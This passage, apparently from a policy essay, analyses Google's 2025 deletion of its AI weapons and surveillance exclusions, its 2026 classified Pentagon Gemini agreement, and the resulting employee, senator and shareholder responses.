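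That doesn't mean every company has to make them. As the newsletter acknowledged, companies such as Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir had stepped in while Google stayed out, so the Pentagon still had suppliers. The case for Google in particular depends on how much better its technology was than theirs. Defense One credited Google with unique cloud and AI capabilities, which were part of the reason the Pentagon had picked it for Maven. If that is right, Google's absence hurt the military, although none of these supporters tried to measure how much.

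A policy specialist and an academic defended the change in more general terms to Defense One. Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a fabulous decision" and said that "helping to protect America is ethical". Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thought the original ban had probably been overzealous. He argued that military and surveillance technology is not unethical in itself and that supporting national security "in the right way" is incredibly important.

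The disagreement is over Himmelreich's condition that the work be done the right way. The surveillance clause and the human rights exclusion were attempts to define the right way, so someone who agrees with him could still want to keep both. Allen's defence covers only work for the United States, but Google also sells to many other governments.

Defense One concluded that the Pentagon, not any single company, must be the main regulator of AI in American combat. There is a strong democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Google. The Pentagon had drafted AI ethics principles in 2019, partly in response to the Maven dispute, and Defense One judged them far more comprehensive than those of most technology companies. But the Pentagon's principles bind only the Pentagon, and Defense One left open whether the new administration would change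 them.

### Trump, contracts and timing

Google deleted the exclusions fifteen days after Donald Trump's second inauguration, at which Pichai and other technology executives had stood behind the new president. EPIC noted that Trump had just overturned his predecessor's executive order on safe AI. On 5 February, the day after the revision, Google told staff it was scrapping some of its diversity hiring targets.

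No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) treated the revision of the AI Principles and the end of Google's diversity programmes as a single decision. The group, a workers' campaign against Project Nimbus, argued that executives wanted military contracts and alignment with the administration. Its best evidence was an internal message in which Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of personnel, reportedly said that ending the programmes would insulate government contracts from "risk".

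Google partly confirmed this reading of the diversity decision. In a statement reported in *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025), it said that, as a federal contractor, it was evaluating changes required by recent court decisions and executive orders. Trump's order threatened contractors that ran "illegal" diversity programmes with liability under a law that allows the government to claim three times its damages. Google faced no comparable pressure to drop the weapons clause. The diversity decision shows that Google was anxious to protect its government business, but not that Trump prompted it to drop the clause.

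A Google spokesperson said the revision had been in the works for much longer. This is hard to check without drafts or dates, but it is consistent with Google having won a place in the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, under the old principles. William Fitzgerald, a former Google policy employee who helped organise the Maven protests, told Olson the company's 2018 retreat had been "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory".

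The spokesperson's statement also doesn't establish the motive. The Washington Post found the exclusions still on Google's website on 30 January, ten days into the new presidency, and a company can prepare a change for a year and then publish it when the political climate is favourable. A person familiar with the decision told Defense One that its main aim was to keep Google "a leading voice in responsible AI". The person also said that the "business landscape is totally altered since 2018" and that it was time to "turn the page on Maven", which comes close to admitting a commercial motive. That motive is much better supported than a wish to please Trump, though his return may explain why Google acted in February.

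### OpenAI and Meta had already moved

Google's competitors had begun to loosen their rules while Joe Biden was still president, which is another reason to doubt that Trump was the main cause. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that until 10 January 2024 OpenAI banned its users from both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy still banned using the service to develop or use weapons but dropped the broader ban on "military and warfare". OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and the ability to discuss suitable national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

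Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI's narrower wording could leave room for the company to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. The change moved OpenAI from a stricter position to roughly the one Google had held since 2018, which Google gave up a year later. However, OpenAI's rules governed its customers, while Google's governed what Google itself would design or deploy.

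On 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making its Llama models available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbade military use.

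Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited competition with China and the interests of the democratic world, much as Hassabis and Manyika later did. But he also said openly what Meta was now permitting and for whom. If Google had done the same, critics would still have objected, but they would have known what Google was permitting.

### The senators' questions

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, tried to get that information from Pichai in a letter dated 19 February 2025 (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They quoted the 2018 exclusions more exactly than most critics had, but left out the benefit-risk test attached to the first exclusion.

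They asked why Google had removed the limits and whether it was already developing or had deployed any AI that "could be considered a weapon", that was used for surveillance in violation of international norms, or that was likely to cause overall harm. For each category, they asked for details of existing projects and how Google would reduce the risks of future ones. They also asked how Google would put into practice what the new principles say about human oversight, due diligence, testing and monitoring.

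Their last question, which returned to Koul's complaint, was whether Google would commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before developing any AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Such a commitment would have restored some outside scrutiny but none of the prohibitions.

The senators gave Google until 7 March to answer. Their party was in the minority, and they had no power to compel a response. Google does not appear to have published one.

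## What military and surveillance work followed, and would the 2018 text have barred it?

Five months after the revision, Google won a Pentagon contract for advanced AI. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). As with the 2022 cloud contract, the ceiling does not show what Google earned.

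On 9 December 2025 Google announced that the same office had chosen its Gemini for Government as the first AI service on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. According to Google Cloud (2025), the service was for unclassified work and would be open to 3 million civilian and military staff. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, announced the following March that they could also use it to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

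A reviewer could have approved all of this work under the 2018 text with little difficulty, because unclassified work for an army is similar to the training and recruitment projects that Pichai had said Google would keep taking on.

### The Anthropic dispute and the classified agreement

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models in classified work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on explicit limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, Nolan reported. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, but the litigation was still going on when Google had to decide whether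 to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted them, and Google could see that it might lose far more than one contract if it refused.

On 27 April 2026, Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology news site, broke the story, and Google confirmed it the next day, according to The Next Web. Classified networks handle sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

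On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the department named the first seven that morning and added Oracle a few hours later. Anthropic was missing because of the dispute over limits, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

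### What the agreement's limits are worth

Google's agreement mentions the two uses that Anthropic had wanted to exclude. It states that the AI system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and "should not be used for" them, but it qualifies this with "without appropriate human oversight and control".

"Should not" is weak language for a contract, where a drafter would normally write "shall not" to forbid something. Experts quoted by Nolan said the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The qualification weakens it further. It certainly applies to autonomous weapons, but it can also be read as applying to mass surveillance, and on that reading mass surveillance under human control would be acceptable. The sentence does not mention surveillance of people outside the United States.

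The agreement gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", Tom's Hardware reported, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that stood in the way of a lawful request. On that reading, if Gemini refused a lawful request to rank a list of people as targets, Google would have to remove the safeguard that caused the refusal.

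OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, also gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and he cautioned that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

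### Applying the 2018 exclusions

The 2018 exclusions governed what Google would "design or deploy". Google designed Gemini, and the War Department says the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on the classified networks, so Google could hardly argue that only its customer was deploying the model. Whether the 2018 text would have barred the work therefore depends on what the department uses Gemini for. The table compares five possible uses with both texts, but which of them actually happen is secret.

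| Possible use of Gemini | 2018 exclusions | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Translating manuals or planning supplies | Not barred | Allowed |
| Suggesting targets for an officer to approve | Arguable: may "directly facilitate" injury, but is not Gemini's principal purpose | Allowed if lawful |
| Selecting targets with no human oversight | Barred if Google adapted the model for it, otherwise arguable | "Should not" happen, but no enforceable ban |
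| Mass profiling of Americans with data bought from brokers | Barred if it violates international norms | "Should not" happen, but no enforceable ban |
| Mass interception of messages abroad | Barred if it violates international norms | Allowed if lawful |

The weapons clause would probably not have barred the agreement itself. Gemini's principal purpose is to answer questions and produce text and code, and an army's use of it to pick targets does not change that purpose. Kelleher (2018) already found it unclear which weapons the "principal purpose" wording referred to, and added that Google had reportedly softened another passage because it could not control all uses of its AI.

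The word "implementation" poses more difficulty for Google. A reviewer could look at each installation of Gemini separately, and a copy used mostly for target lists would have facilitating injury as its principal implementation. Google would also come closer to breaching the clause each time it adjusted a filter for one customer, because the altered model would no longer be purely general-purpose. If the Pentagon asked Google to stop Gemini from refusing to select targets and Google did so, it would be designing something that directly facilitates injury, which the clause would have barred fairly clearly.

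The 2018 text and the agreement conflict more directly on surveillance, because the 2018 surveillance clause had no "principal purpose" wording and applied whatever else a technology did. The agreement requires only that a use be lawful. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy commercial data about Americans and feed it to AI systems, and that this amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Such a programme could be legal in the United States and still fail the necessity and proportionality tests that Google's reviewers had adopted by 2022. The 2018 text would have required Google to refuse a programme that failed those tests, but the agreement gives Google no veto.

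The other two exclusions would have added little. The human rights exclusion covered only a technology's purpose, so it would have allowed Gemini for much the same reason as the weapons clause. The overall-harm exclusion left Google to weigh benefits against risks, as it still does. It is hard to see how anyone could weigh them for "any lawful government purpose", since the risks depend on uses that Google does not choose and cannot block.

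So the 2018 text would have let Google put Gemini on classified networks, but these terms would have been hard to reconcile with it. To respect that text, the contract would have needed binding limits on weapons and surveillance, or at least a right for Google to refuse particular uses. It is doubtful that Google would have insisted on either, since it signed the Nimbus contract while the 2018 exclusions were in force and did not bind Israel to them.

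Secrecy makes it hard to reach a firmer conclusion. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May 2026 that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on board a drone, so fully autonomous weapons are a less likely use for now than drawing up target lists or profiling people, which don't require an onboard model. If the military uses Gemini for either of those tasks, outsiders may never learn of it, and that would be equally true if Google had kept the exclusions.

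### Cloud services for immigration enforcement

Google also sells cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) involved in immigration enforcement. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began campaigning against these sales after DHS officers shot and killed two people in January 2026 (Turner's essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Google has responded to such criticism by saying that immigration agents are using commercially available cloud services.

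That would have been a fairly good answer under the 2018 text. Rented storage and computing are not weapons, and the old principles listed general availability as a factor to weigh. The surveillance clause could have applied if an agency used Google's cloud to track people indiscriminately, but Google could still have replied that it had neither designed nor deployed the tracking system. That defence is much weaker for the classified agreement, where Google supplies the model itself. Turner's essay does not identify any DHS system that would have broken the clause.

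### Google's review and Hassabis's claim

Google says its contracts go through a consistent review under its AI Principles. The best evidence that this review can still stop a project is Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reported that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

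If the drones were meant to carry weapons, the deleted clause would have covered that software, and it counts in Google's favour that it turned down such work a year after dropping the rule. The decision also fits the distinction between general-purpose and bespoke work, since Google declined to build a special tool for drones in February and supplied its standard model in April. But Google gave the government a different reason, and the public learned of the review only because a reporter saw the records. If Google had still had a published exclusion, anyone could have predicted the decision.

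Hassabis made a broader claim of continuity, telling Perrigo in April 2025 that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said this a year before the classified agreement, so he was not defending that deal. He was answering a question about whether he had compromised on DeepMind's old condition against military use, and he first conceded that Google had "updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous. He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that international law and human rights were "all still in there".

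Hassabis was right that the benefit-risk test had survived. The references to international law and human rights also remained, but they no longer excluded anything, and the weapons and surveillance clauses were gone. Turner objected that Hassabis had announced the changes himself and that "both statements cannot be true", which is correct on a literal reading. A kinder interpretation is that Hassabis saw the exclusions as mere applications of the benefit-risk test, but the 2018 text does not support that view, because its weapons clause applied regardless of the benefits.

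In the same interview, Hassabis said Google's bespoke work would focus on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he treated widely available models as more of a commodity. The classified agreement mostly fits this description because Gemini is a general product, but the duty to adjust Gemini's filters for the Pentagon does not fit it.

### Letters, votes and resignations

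On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to reject the deal, arguing that refusal was the only way to prevent misuse of Google's AI. The number of signatories later reached around a thousand, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, but Google did not back down. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker defended the company's position to staff. Google said in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but the researcher complained that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement.

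In 2018, a petition with about four times as many signatures helped end the Maven contract. Conditions had also changed since then. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power. Google could also point out that most of its competitors had signed similar terms.

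DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, and sought to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind backed the bid, but that figure does not measure support among other staff. Later in May Google declined the request but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service, which the CWU welcomed. The workers also wanted Google to restore its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. That description of the commitment is broader than the 2018 text.

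Proposal 11, a shareholder proposal at Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, called for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could let customers use its products for "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" where governments overreach. Zevin Asset Management led the coalition of more than 40 investors behind it, which held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, less than 1% of the company. The investors wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its tools and whether it would step in if it found misuse (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Under the classified agreement, Google has no right to veto a lawful use.

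Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted for the proposal against the board's advice. In its voting record, NBIM explained that it will consider backing a well-founded request when a company's reporting does not meet its needs as an investor. It did not call for Google to leave defence work. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency". The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens also opposed the proposal, which cited Project Nimbus, because they thought it singled out Israel.

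The proposal won 6.01% of the vote. Alphabet's Class B shares, almost all held by insiders, carry ten votes each and 58.9% of the voting power, so no proposal could pass without them. But *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimated that even without the Class B votes, support would have been about 18.5%, which means most outside shareholders who voted opposed even a report.

Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June. Before the deal, he had drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff never gave him an answer. Once Google had signed, he wrote, he "just couldn't do any more work". He concluded that ethically minded executives cannot be relied on to resist pressure, and he called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

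Turner's strongest argument concerns the 2014 promise. He quotes Hassabis as saying that no technology from DeepMind would "be used for military or intelligence purposes", and the classified agreement is plainly incompatible with that. He also argues that the deal appears to violate the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. This is less certain, because Google has supplied a general model to a military that might use it in such weapons, and whether that counts as "support" for them is disputable.

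René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the deal. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, shared Turner's doubts about relying on trust in executives and set them out in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*. Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge, left Google in August. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon agreement.

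Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on running electricity grids more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Her objection goes well beyond the 2018 exclusions. She told colleagues in her resignation letter that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would do more harm than good.
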